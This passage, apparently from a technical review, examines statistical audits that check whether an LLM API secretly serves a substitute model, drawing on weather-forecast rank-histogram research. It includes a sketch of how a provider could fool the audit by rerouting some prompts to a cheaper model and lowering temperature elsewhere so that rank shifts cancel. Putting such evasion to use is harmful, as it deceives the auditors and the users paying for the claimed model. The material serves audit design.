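Even a blatant substitute helps the auditor only to a limited extent. If every substituted response scored above all of its references, the distance at q = 0.1 would still be only q²/3, or 0.0033, and by the rule the auditor would need about 140 queries for a better than even chance of detection. With 200 queries, the rank test in *API-TAIL* had a power of 0.00 against 10% substitution by a related model, partly because q was low and partly because *API-TAIL* raised the cut-off to tolerate ordinary variation among honest deployments.

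The calculation assumes that q is the same for every prompt. A provider could instead choose which prompts to reroute, and the distance would then depend on how the substitute behaves on those prompts.

### What the controlled experiments found

Zhu and colleagues measured the rank test's power in simulated audits with the standard 100 prompts and 30-token responses. They varied q from 0 to 1, ran 500 trials for each setting and counted how often the test rejected equality at the 5% level. The power AUC is the average power over all values of q.

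The rank test was compared with two others, MMD and KS. The MMD test compares response strings by a similarity measure, and the KS test uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' log-rank scores. Each test used 100 paid API responses, which for MMD were 10 responses to each of 10 prompts. The amount of local computing differed because the rank and KS tests drew 100 reference responses for every prompt.

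A power AUC near 0.05 means no detection. A test that can't distinguish two models still rejects at its false-alarm rate, so a 5% test has a power of 0.05 at every q, which gives an AUC of 0.05. With 100 queries, the rank test's power AUC can't exceed about 0.90, no matter how obvious the substitute is, because too few responses come from the substitute when q is low.

The table below shows the results for quantized copies. The last column gives a rough query count, converted from the rank test's power AUC using the rules above and assuming a tilted histogram.

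| Substitute | Rank test | MMD | KS | Queries for 80% power at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 | 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 | 400 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 | no estimate |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 | no estimate |

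At q = 0.1 the counts rise to between 2,500 and 8,000 for the 4-bit copies and about 40,000 for the 8-bit Llama.

The rank test did not detect the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. Both 95% intervals run from about 0.043 to 0.055, which includes the false-alarm rate. MMD scored slightly higher on Mistral, at 0.090, but it also rejected an unaltered Mistral 13.8% of the time when the model ran on a different graphics card, so its result here may have little to do with quantization.

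The KS figures near zero show that this test rejected too rarely. A properly calibrated 5% test could not average 0.001, even if the API served the claimed model. This is probably because the KS calculation treats the two sets of scores as independent samples, when both came from the same 100 prompts. Differences between prompts largely cancel out, so the gap between the sets is smaller than it would be for independent samples. Some of the rank test's lead over KS is therefore due to a badly set KS cut-off.

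Hidden system prompts were much easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral and Gemma with three system prompts meant to disable safety training. The rank test's power AUC ranged from 0.858 to 0.895, compared with 0.753 to 0.816 for MMD and 0.854 to 0.873 for KS. The rank test scored highest in all six cases, but it was so close to its ceiling that we can infer little about how it would compare on subtler changes.

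To test fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama and Mistral on 500 examples for five passes, using either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test had the highest power AUC throughout and detected the change within the first pass. It also generally did best when they replaced one model with another, in pairwise comparisons among two Llama models, two Gemma models and Mistral.

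The rank test's power depended heavily on the type of prompt. For the 4-bit Gemma, its power AUC fell from 0.392 on everyday conversations to 0.297 on mathematics problems and 0.136 on coding tasks. By the same rough conversion, an audit with coding prompts would need about 360 queries instead of 80. This may be because answers to coding questions tend to begin with stock lines that take up nearly all of the 30 tokens.

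Zhu and colleagues write that the rank test beat both alternatives in seven of the eight mathematics and coding comparisons where detection was feasible. In their published figures it did so in six, because MMD was ahead on coding prompts for both the 4-bit Gemma (0.170 to 0.136) and the 8-bit Llama (0.143 to 0.093). The rank test still did better overall, but its margins over MMD were mostly modest. The reference models all date from 2024 and have at most 11 billion parameters. Larger models often change less when quantized, so these query counts may be too low for them.

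### Passing is weaker than being equal

A provider that answered every request with the 8-bit Llama would pass a 100-query audit about 70% of the time. One that used the 8-bit Gemma would pass about as often as an honest provider. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the audit found no convincing difference. How much that counts as evidence depends on which differences the audit could have detected.

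An auditor who wants evidence in a provider's favor can calculate an upper confidence bound on the CvM distance, which is the largest distance still plausible given the data. The 95% bound is the distance at which a histogram at least as flat as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. At larger distances, such a histogram would be even less likely.

If a 100-query audit gives ω² = 0.12, a typical value for an honest provider, and the only possible fault is a tilt, the upper bound on the distance is about 0.006, equivalent to a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The audit therefore rules out full substitution by the 4-bit Mistral, whose distance is about 0.023. It does not rule out the 8-bit Llama on every request, or the 4-bit Mistral at q = 0.5, where the distance is a quarter as large as under full substitution.

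The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With the same ω², the auditor would need about 2,500 queries to rule out the 4-bit Mistral at q = 0.1.

Without an assumption about the shape, the upper bound is 0.029, about five times the bound for a tilt. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true cumulative distribution lies within √(1.84/n) of the observed one everywhere, which is 0.136 for 100 ranks. The observed distance is ω²/n = 0.0012, and its square root is 0.035. Adding 0.136 to this root and squaring the sum gives the bound.

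To use either bound, the auditor must set the largest acceptable distance before the audit. The provider passes if the upper bound is below that limit and fails if there is convincing evidence that the distance is above it. Many audits of 100 queries will support neither result, and the auditor should report them as inconclusive. Even a very low upper bound applies only to the pooled ranks, so it can't rule out differences that cancel between prompts or that don't affect the score.

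### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong

Choosing n is hard because the auditor doesn't know the distance in advance. Buying queries in batches, calculating a p-value after each one and stopping when it falls below 0.05 breaks the guarantee against false accusations, because each look is another chance for a false alarm. In a simple test of an average, ten evenly spaced looks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%, and the rank test has the same problem. Repeating separate audits has a similar effect. An honest provider that faces one 5% test every week has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year.

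*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this problem for weather forecasts with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it.

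If ranks are uniform, any probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a valid bet that pays f(r) per dollar staked. Suppose an auditor suspects that the target's scores are too high and chooses f(r) = 2r, which pays more than a dollar when r is above one half. Ranks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.85 pay $1.80, $1.60, $1.90, $0.60 and $1.70 per dollar. If the auditor stakes the whole balance each time, one dollar grows to $5.58.

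If the provider is honest, the probability that the balance ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level, the auditor can therefore reject as soon as the balance reaches $20, without fixing the number of queries n in advance. A balance of $5.58 isn't enough to reject, but the auditor can keep querying, because checking the balance along the way doesn't raise the probability of a false rejection above 5%.

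The auditor also has to choose a density without knowing what the fault looks like. Before each new observation, Arnold and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the earlier ranks and use it as the next bet. A beta distribution has two parameters and can form a slope, a U or a dome. They place no bets on the first ten observations, because a distribution fitted to so little data could be badly wrong. They also mix each bet with a safe one that always returns the stake, so that a single unexpected rank can't wipe out the balance.

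They also give a version for whole-number ranks, which estimates each rank's frequency separately, but they expect it to need much larger samples even with 20 or 50 ranks. With m = 100, the beta version is more practical for an API audit. The auditor should use the corrected formula for r, because the original can give exactly 0 or 1, where a beta density may be zero or infinite.

In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, e-values had power comparable to that of established tests with a fixed sample size. For a normal score with a shift of half a standard deviation, an auditor who bet on exactly the right density would reach $20 after about 25 queries on average. With a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it would take about 600. An auditor who has to learn the density would need more queries in both cases. The audit saves the most queries when the fault is much larger than the auditor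 expected, since it then ends after a few queries instead of using all the planned ones.

Sequential testing can also catch faults that come and go. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who checks a year of forecasts at once and finds a flat histogram because the bias changed direction halfway through. A running balance might have reached $20 before the change, and the rejection would stand regardless of later results. A long audit could likewise produce a flat histogram if the provider changed its sampling temperature from too low to too high partway through. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends e-values for rank histograms because forecasts arrive one after another, and applies them to wind speed forecasts over Europe.

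A balance that stays below $20 doesn't clear the provider, no matter how many queries the auditor has bought. To clear the provider, the auditor needs an upper bound on the distance that also stays valid when checked repeatedly. Arnold and colleagues point to work by Howard and Ramdas on confidence sequences, which are bands around a cumulative distribution that hold at every sample size simultaneously. With such a band, the auditor could update the bound after each query and stop once it fell below the acceptable limit. The band has to be wider than one for a single fixed n, so clearing an honest provider this way would take more queries than the fixed-sample figures indicate.

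## How forecasts that are always wrong produce a flat histogram

Sending more queries reveals a small fault only if the fault changes the pooled ranks. Some faults barely change them, because errors on different occasions push the ranks in opposite directions. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* gives an example of forecasts that were wrong on every occasion but produced an almost flat histogram.

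### Hamill's three students

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) restated the example as a simulation. For each day, the simulation draws a number μ from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In weather terms, μ represents everything a forecaster could know about the atmosphere. The simulation then draws the observed value from N(μ, 1). An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts N(μ, 1).

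Hamill's forecaster also knows μ but hands the job to one of three students, picked at random each day:

- The high student issues N(μ + 0.5, 1), which is half a standard deviation too high.
- The low student issues N(μ − 0.5, 1), which is half a standard deviation too low.
- The wide student centres the forecast correctly but gives it a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

The students issue whole distributions instead of ensembles, so the simulation replaces the rank with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the observed one. If a temperature forecast is a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 2, and the observed temperature is 17, the PIT is 0.84. The PIT is the exact percentile that the rank statistic r estimates.

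The table gives the percentage of days on which the PIT falls in each fifth of the scale.

| Forecasts | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High student | 36.6 | 23.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Low student | 9.0 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 23.1 | 36.6 |
| High and low together | 22.8 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Wide student | 13.7 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 13.7 |
| All three together | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 19.8 |

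The observed value tends to land in the lower part of the high student's forecasts and the upper part of the low student's. Together these cases fill both ends of the histogram and make a U. Too many observed values land near the middle of the wide student's forecasts, which makes a dome that fills the hollow in the U almost exactly.

The formula for the pooled histogram takes three steps:

1. Take a student with bias δ and standard deviation σ. The value that has probability p below it in this student's forecast is μ + δ + σz, where z = Φ⁻¹(p).
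2. The PIT is at most p when the observed value is at most μ + δ + σz. The observed value comes from N(μ, 1), so this happens with probability Φ(δ + σz). The day's μ has dropped out.
3. Averaging over the three students gives the share of days with a PIT of at most p:

H(p) = ⅓ [Φ(z − 0.5) + Φ(1.3z) + Φ(z + 0.5)]

For a perfectly flat histogram, H(p) would equal p. Gneiting and colleagues report that the difference never exceeds 0.0032.

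The 1.3 can be roughly derived from the size of the bias. For a small bias a, pooling equal numbers of forecasts that are too high by a and too low by a changes the cumulative distribution by about −½a²zφ(z). Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1 + s changes it by about +szφ(z). The two faults therefore distort the histogram in the same pattern but with opposite signs. With two biased students for each wide one, they cancel when s = a², so a bias of 0.5 needs a standard deviation of about 1.25. Hamill's 1.3 works a little better near the ends of the histogram, where the approximation is poorer.

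Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days, and their 20-bin histogram looked flat. If the PIT were uniform, each bin would hold 500 days on average, and chance would typically move the count by about 22. The expected count for Hamill's forecaster is 528 in each of the two end bins and closer to 500 in all the others.

The gap is never more than 0.0032, so the Cramér–von Mises (CvM) distance D is at most 0.0032², or about 0.00001. Detection takes about 0.46/D cases, so the CvM test would need at least roughly 45,000. Integrating the squared gap gives a distance about half that limit, which raises the number of cases needed to about 94,000. With 10,000 cases, the fault adds only 0.05 to the average of ω², far too little to make rejection likely. If the high student worked alone, the test would have a better than even chance of catching the student after about 20 days.

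### Forecasts with an exactly flat histogram

Hamill's histogram is only nearly flat, so a huge sample would show that his forecasts are wrong. Gneiting and colleagues describe two other forecasters whose pooled PIT is exactly uniform. The CvM distance from uniformity is zero for both, so the test could not detect their errors however many cases it used.

The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every day. Over the long run, the observed values follow exactly this distribution, because μ and the randomness left on each day each contribute a variance of 1. The PIT is therefore uniform. The forecast can still be badly wrong on a particular day. Averaged over all days, the observed value has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast's 90th percentile, but the chance is 21% when μ is 1 and about one in 400 when μ is −1.

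The unfocused forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin to decide which way to shift the forecast. On heads, the forecast is an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + 1, 1), and on tails it is an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ − 1, 1). Every forecast is therefore off-centre by 0.5. The observed value falls below the forecast's median 69% of the time after heads and 31% of the time after tails, which averages to 50%.

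The same cancellation happens at every other percentile. Suppose that on heads days the forecast's p-quantile lies x above μ. By the definition of the mixture, p is the average of Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1). The tails forecast is the heads forecast moved down by 1, so its p-quantile lies x − 1 above μ. The observed value falls below the heads quantile with probability Φ(x) and below the tails quantile with probability Φ(x − 1), and the average of these is p.

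Errors in spread can also cancel. Gneiting and colleagues construct an example with two kinds of day that occur equally often. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 on volatile days and 0.25 on calm ones. One version of their forecaster uses standard deviations of about 0.79 and 0.40, which is too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm days. The PIT pooled over all days is exactly uniform. These forecasts also have a lower average variance than the ideal ones, so a user who chooses the narrowest forecasts among those with a flat histogram could reject the ideal forecaster.

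Checking how often the observed value falls inside a stated range doesn't reveal the problem either. In the simulation of 10,000 days, the central 50% range contained the observed value 51.2% of the time for the ideal forecaster, 51.3% for the climatological one, 50.1% for the unfocused one and 50.9% for Hamill's, so the ideal forecaster was, by chance, only the third closest to 50%.

### Which kind of calibration a flat histogram supports

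To say what these forecasters get right, Gneiting and colleagues separate three kinds of calibration. In their notation, F is the cumulative distribution that the forecaster issues on a given day and G is the one from which nature draws the observed value. Each condition concerns an average over days as the number of days grows without limit:

- Probabilistic calibration requires the average of G(F⁻¹(p)) to approach p for every p between 0 and 1. Over all days together, the observed value must fall below the forecast's 30th percentile 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile.
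- Marginal calibration requires the average of F to equal the average of G. If the forecasts give a 12% chance of frost on average, frost must occur on 12% of days.
- Exceedance calibration requires the average of G⁻¹(F(x)) to approach x for every threshold x. On each day, find the probability that the forecast gives to values below x, then find the value that has the same probability below it under nature's distribution. These values must average x.

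The three conditions are logically independent, and Gneiting and colleagues found an example for every combination of passing and failing. Six of the forecasters are enough to show how little one condition implies about the others:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Probabilistic | Marginal | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | yes | yes | no |
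| Unfocused | mixture, off-centre by 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| Hamill's | one of three students | almost | no | no |
| Mean-biased | N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1) at random | no | no | yes |
| Sign-biased | N(−μ, 1) | no | yes | yes |

A flat histogram is evidence of probabilistic calibration only, not of the properties in the other two columns. Gneiting and colleagues prove that, if the observed values are not too strongly dependent on one another, the PIT values become uniform exactly when the forecasts are probabilistically calibrated.

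A forecaster can check marginal calibration separately by averaging all the issued distributions and comparing the result with the distribution of the observed values. Two of the forecasters with flat histograms fail this check, because the observed values have a variance of 2, while the averaged forecasts have a variance of 2.4 for Hamill's forecaster and 2.5 for the unfocused one. The climatological forecaster passes. All three would fail a check of exceedance calibration, but that check uses the inverse of nature's distribution, which Gneiting and colleagues knew of no obvious way to estimate from one observed value per day.

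Even all three conditions together, which they call strong calibration, still concern averages. They doubted that strong calibration would guarantee ideal forecasts, although they had no counterexample. Complete calibration is much stricter, because it requires a condition to hold over every subsequence of days as well as over all of them. Hamill's forecaster fails it, because the days when the high student is on duty form a subsequence whose histogram slopes steeply. Taken literally, complete probabilistic calibration allows almost no error, because if the forecasts kept missing in the same direction by more than some fixed amount, however rarely, those days would form a failing subsequence.

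Mason, Tippett and colleagues (2011), in *Reply*, explain why a user should care about the stricter version. People mostly verify old forecasts to learn how far to trust today's. If the observed value has exceeded the highest of nine members 10% of the time, the user wants to know whether the chance is also 10% for today's ensemble, which can't be inferred from reliability on average. With a finite record, a forecaster can't check every subsequence but can check a few groups chosen in advance.

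### Matching the spread to the error

The same reply contains a recipe for producing a flat histogram from poor forecasts. Suppose the observed values have variance a, the ensemble means have variance b, and the covariance between the two is c. If everything is normal and the forecasts are right on average, the histogram will be approximately flat whenever the variance within each ensemble is

a + b − 2c

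The pooled ranks are evenly distributed if the variance of the members around the ensemble mean equals the variance of the gap between the observed value and that mean. The ensemble mean doesn't have to be a good forecast, and Mason and colleagues note that it can even be negatively correlated with the observed values.

The recipe accounts for all the flat histograms from the simulation with μ. The last row adds a forecaster who mistakes warm days for cold ones and compensates with a very wide forecast.

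| Forecaster | a | b | c | a + b − 2c | Variance of each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climatological | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unfocused | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Hamill's | 2 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.23 on average |
| Reversed, N(−μ, 5) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |

The reversed forecaster is worse than someone who ignores the weather. On a day when μ is 1, the observed value has a 98% chance of landing in the upper half of the forecast, yet the PIT values pooled over all days are still exactly uniform.

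Dirkson and Buehner, in their December 2025 preprint, worked out what this means for real ensembles. They start from exchangeability and ask what it requires of means, variances and correlations. They use the term climatological variance for how much one member, or the truth, varies from occasion to occasion over the whole record, as opposed to the spread among members on one day. The truth is exchangeable with the members, as far as these quantities go, if three conditions hold:

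1. The members and the truth have the same long-run mean.
2. They have the same climatological variance.
3. Two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the truth.

A flat histogram needs less than this. Dirkson and Buehner found that condition 1 is enough if the excess in climatological variance is exactly twice the excess in covariance. In symbols, with σx² and σy² for the climatological variances of a member and the truth, Cxx for the covariance between two members and Cxy for the covariance between a member and the truth, the balance is

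σx² − σy² = 2(Cxx − Cxy)

This is the same recipe as before, because the variance within an ensemble averages σx² − Cxx, and in a large ensemble b is Cxx and c is Cxy.

They tested the balance on simulated normal data with 50 members and 100,000 cases, giving the truth a climatological variance of 1. Each member had a climatological variance of 4 in one experiment and 0.6 in another. Both histograms were flat apart from small random variations. For jointly normal data, the flatness is exact. Ranks depend only on the differences between values, and under the balance the mean squared difference is the same for every pair of the 51 values, including pairs that contain the truth. When the values are jointly normal with equal means, these mean squared differences determine the whole distribution of the differences, so the truth is as likely as any member to take a given rank.

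The individual forecasts were far off. In the experiment with a variance of 4, the members were too extreme whenever they predicted something unusual. When the ensemble mean is 3, the truth averages about 1.6, which is near the 5th percentile of the members. When the ensemble mean is −3, the truth is near the 95th percentile. In the experiment with a variance of 0.6, the members were not extreme enough. When the ensemble mean is 1, the truth averages about 1.4, near the 90th percentile. Warnings of extreme heat based on these ensembles would have been far too frequent in the first experiment and too rare in the second.

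In another of their experiments, the members were too cold by 0.3 and had a climatological variance of 1.09. These two faults cancelled in the comparison of spread with error, but the histogram had a visible slope and dome.

Dirkson and Buehner tested whether the balance occurs outside simulations by examining Canada's operational global ensemble, which has 20 members. They took its five-day temperature forecasts from 12 July to 12 September at a pressure of 925 hPa, several hundred metres above sea level, and used the weather service's own best estimate of actual conditions as the truth. Over the southeastern United States, the members usually had much more climatological variance than the truth, and excess covariance compensated for it. After the researchers removed the average warm bias at each grid point, the rank histogram was approximately flat, but the ensemble still predicted temperatures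 in the top 5% too often.

The example covers two summer months in a region chosen because it shows the pattern, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is. The researchers found the same balance off the coast of British Columbia and in parts of Canada, and they write that the two excesses also tend to have the same sign in other regions and for other variables. They suspect a link with the way forecasts start from the observed state of the atmosphere, but don't settle on an explanation.

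They propose replacing the single check with three statistics, calculated for each location and each forecast range:

- the mean bias, μx − μy, where μx and μy are the long-run means of a member and the truth
- the variance bias, σx² − σy²
- the predictability bias, r − R, where r is the correlation between two members and R is the correlation between a member and the truth

All three statistics should be close to zero. In the two experiments with flat histograms, the variance bias was 3 and −0.4. Values that large would be hard to overlook. The unfocused forecaster would have a variance bias of 0.5. Because each statistic measures one fault, an excess in one can't hide an excess in another.

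The three statistics would not detect the climatological forecaster's failure to use available information. An ensemble drawn from N(0, 2) each day is exchangeable with the observed values over the whole record, so all three are zero. Scoring rules do penalise this failure. The statistics also cover only means, variances and correlations, and Dirkson and Buehner assume that the biases stay the same throughout the record.

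### U shapes that do not mean too little spread

Cancellation can also make an uneven histogram misleading. Hamill warned that a U shape, which forecasters usually attribute to too little spread, can also come from conditional bias, an error that changes with the occasion. For example, the high and low students both use exactly the right standard deviation, but their pooled histogram is U-shaped.

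Whether wider forecasts would help depends on whether the forecaster knows which student is on duty. If not, the bias of half a standard deviation is one more source of uncertainty, and a wider forecast describes it fairly. If the duty roster is available, the forecaster should shift each student's forecast by half a standard deviation to remove the bias and leave the spread alone. Widening the forecasts instead would flatten the histogram but leave every forecast off-centre. In an API audit, the list of prompts corresponds to the roster, so a U-shaped histogram may mean that the target scores too high on some prompts and too low on others, with normal variation on each.

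Marzban and colleagues found a case in which the usual reading points the wrong way. In their simulations, members correlated at 0.9 with one another and with the truth. Giving the members too much climatological variance mostly produced a U, although forecasters would expect a dome. Dirkson and Buehner reworked the case in which each member has four times the truth's climatological variance, and the numbers explain the U:

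| | Original | Members halved | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological variance of a member (truth = 1) | 4 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Variance within an ensemble | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Variance of the gap between truth and ensemble mean | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Histogram | U | flat | flat |

In the original ensemble, the members scatter less than the truth does around the ensemble mean because that mean varies too much from day to day. Halving every member's departure from the long-run average corrects this and cuts the variance within each ensemble to a quarter. A forecaster who read the U shape as a sign of too little spread would instead add random noise to the members until the histogram became flat. That would more than double the variance within each ensemble, push the climatological variance further from the truth, and weaken the correlation between the forecasts and the weather.

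Both corrected ensembles have a flat histogram, so the forecaster can't use it to determine which correction was right. Dirkson and Buehner consider this a practical danger because forecasting centres often tune their ensembles by adding spread until it matches the error.

Observation errors can contribute to a U-shaped histogram because they make the observed values more variable than the truth. Dome-shaped histograms are easier to interpret. In Dirkson and Buehner's calculations, whenever the spread exceeded the error, proper calibration required less spread, and sometimes other changes too.

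A U-shaped histogram is usually read as a sign that the ensemble members are too close together, and that reading is still often correct. Marzban and colleagues collected 19 years of temperature and wind forecasts from a ten-member ensemble at 90 weather stations in the United States, and most of the histograms were U-shaped. They then rescaled each member to have the same mean and climatological variance as the observations. All 90 histograms were U-shaped after the rescaling, and they concluded that the members were too close together. Dirkson and Buehner's results support correcting the mean and variance before interpreting the histogram. They found that when the forecasts are right on average and have the right climatological variance, a spread smaller than the error always means the ensemble needs more spread.

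## Differences that cancel across prompts

The rank-based uniformity test pools one rank per prompt, so opposite errors on different prompts can cancel and the test can miss a substitute model. Hamill's three students produced an almost flat histogram for the same reason.

Let Fₓ(p) be the probability that the rank statistic r is at most p on prompt x, and let F(p) be the average of Fₓ(p) over all prompts. If the models agree, Fₓ(p) = p for every prompt. If they don't, the average distance from uniformity on a single prompt has two parts:

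average of ∫ (Fₓ(p) − p)² dp = ∫ (F(p) − p)² dp + average of ∫ (Fₓ(p) − F(p))² dp

The first part is the CvM distance D of the pooled histogram. The second part measures how much the prompts differ from one another and does not affect D.

### Two halves that hide each other

Suppose the reference model's scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution. Suppose also that the target scores half a standard deviation higher than the reference on half the prompts and half a standard deviation lower on the rest.

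1. Write z = Φ⁻¹(p). The share of ranks at or below p is Φ(z − 0.5) on the prompts with high scores and Φ(z + 0.5) on the prompts with low scores.
2. The pooled share is the average of the two. At p = 0.2 the shares are 0.090 and 0.366, which average 0.228, so the gap from uniformity is only 0.028.
3. For a small shift d, the gap is about −½d²zφ(z). Squaring it and averaging over the scale gives D ≈ d⁴/(24π√3), or 0.0077d⁴.

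For d = 0.5 the formula gives 0.00048, and integrating numerically without the approximation gives 0.00044. The distance on any single prompt is about 0.023, so pooling hides 98% of it.

With the standard 100 queries, the pooled test would reject about 7% of the time, hardly more often than for an honest provider. It would need about 1,000 queries to reject 70% of the time and 1,200 to reject 80%. An auditor who tested only the prompts with high scores would need about 35 queries to reach the same 80%.

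Smaller shifts are much harder to detect when they cancel, because D then depends on the fourth power of d instead of the square. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the rule n = 0.46/D gives about 80 queries for one half alone and about 16,000 for the two halves pooled.

The shifts have to cancel fairly closely, though. If 60% of the prompts shift up by half a standard deviation and 40% shift down by the same amount, the same rule gives about 340 queries. With a 75–25 split, it gives about 75 queries.

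The cancellation leaves a shallow U-shaped rank histogram, which the Cramér–von Mises test detects poorly. The Jolliffe–Primo test for convexity would need about 350 queries for 80% power instead of 1,200.

### Do real differences share a direction?

No published study seems to have measured how the direction of log-rank shifts varies from prompt to prompt. The indirect evidence differs by type of substitute model.

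Hidden system prompts probably move most ranks in the same direction, at least the ones that Zhu and colleagues tried. Opposite shifts could not have produced power AUCs of 0.858 and above. Even if half the ranks were exactly 0 and half exactly 1, the distance would be only 1/12, and the power AUC with 100 queries would be about 0.8, so most of the ranks must have moved towards the same end. *API-TAIL* also treats default system prompts as a shift of the whole batch. A milder instruction, such as one to write formally, could still make casual answers less typical of the reference model and technical answers more typical.

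The closest evidence on quantization comes from studies of decisions rather than free text. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested compressed versions of two decision models. One 4-bit version of the larger, 27-billion-parameter model changed 1,000 decisions (3.20%) with no measurable change in accuracy. Changing only the software that ran the uncompressed model altered about 155 decisions, so most of the 1,000 changes probably came from quantization. Across all the versions tested, between 83 and 769 decisions got worse, while the net change was between 1 and 297. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) explains that overall accuracy stays the same whenever as many answers turn from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

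*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score the quality of responses. It modelled quantization as adding random noise to the difference between two responses' scores. The noise had mean zero, so it favored neither response on average. For six models and 6,765 comparisons each, the share of decisions that quantization changed at each size of score difference was close to the prediction.

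Log-rank shifts may not cancel across prompts as well as changes in accuracy do. If the reference model nearly always gives one answer, any other answer is unusual for it and gets a higher log-rank score, whether or not that answer is correct. Quantization therefore tends to tilt the histogram up to the right, especially at low temperatures.

When the reference model is less certain, some of the noise cancels. Suppose it gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and quantization moves the difference between their log-probabilities by 0.5, up on some prompts and down on others. The more likely token's probability becomes 0.87 or 0.71. If both cases are equally common, the average is 0.79, so changes of 0.07 and 0.09 on individual prompts shift the average by only 0.01.

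The experiment that Zhu and colleagues used to choose log-rank is evidence of a shared tilt for 4-bit quantization. For Gemma, the AUROC still differed from 0.5 after averaging over ten prompts. The rank test detected the 8-bit Llama more often on mathematics (power AUC 0.253) than on everyday conversations, but the scores could have shifted in opposite directions on the two topics, because ω² doesn't measure direction.

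Fine-tuning on one domain is more likely to dilute a difference than to cancel it. If a provider trains the model further on medical questions, its answers to those may change a lot while its other answers barely change. If a quarter of the prompts are affected, D shrinks to a sixteenth of what it would be if all of them were, the same reduction as when q = 0.25. Zhu and colleagues reported only pooled results for fine-tuning.

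A provider could also create this cancellation deliberately. Most substitutes shift ranks to the right, while a lower temperature shifts them to the left. A provider could therefore send coding prompts to a cheaper model and answer everything else with the genuine model at a slightly lower temperature. Lowering the temperature costs nothing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against a provider that knows how the audit works.

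### How forecasters split their histograms

Forecasters use stratification to look for errors that cancel. They split the occasions into groups and check the ranks of each group separately. A reliable ensemble should produce a flat histogram in every group.

Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, applied this to the European Centre's 50-member temperature forecasts at five places. He sorted the forecasts into five equal groups by expected accuracy, calculated from each forecast's own spread of probabilities. Those with the highest expected accuracy were generally the least reliable, and they tended to be too cold. Warming every forecast by the same amount would not have solved the problem, so he recommended a separate correction for each group.

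Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, found a case of cancellation in 360 five-day temperature forecasts from four winters at Beauvais, France. The pooled histogram looked flat (p = 0.23). When they split the record into cold, medium and warm conditions, the p-value fell to 0.011, and the forecasts were biased in opposite directions in cold and warm conditions. At Slatina, Romania, the pooled histogram was U-shaped, and splitting by forecast wind speed showed that the forecasts were too cold in light winds and slightly too warm otherwise.

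The choice of groups mattered at Beauvais, where splitting by wind speed gave a p-value of 0.15. The result with a p-value of 0.011 is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers tried two groupings at each of the two stations, out of six, that passed the pooled test. The probability that at least one of four such tests gives a p-value that low by luck is about 4%. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (2020) reports a similar case, a temperature forecast for Nuremberg that passed an overall check but failed a conditional one.

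### Groups that make a perfect forecast look wrong

A forecaster must not group cases by the observed value alone. On the warmest days, the observation tends to rank high even in a perfect ensemble, because some of those days turned out warmer than anyone could have predicted. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting incentive the forecaster's dilemma, in which a forecaster whose predictions are checked only after disasters does best by always predicting a disaster.

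An auditor who made the same mistake would reject honest providers. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain kind of request half the time, and its refusals use stock phrases that score lower than any of its answers. If the auditor groups the API's refusals separately, their ranks will all fall between 0 and 0.5. The distance D is then 1/12, so by the 0.46/D rule about six refusals would be enough to reject an honest provider. Grouping by the length or language of the API's response can cause the same problem.

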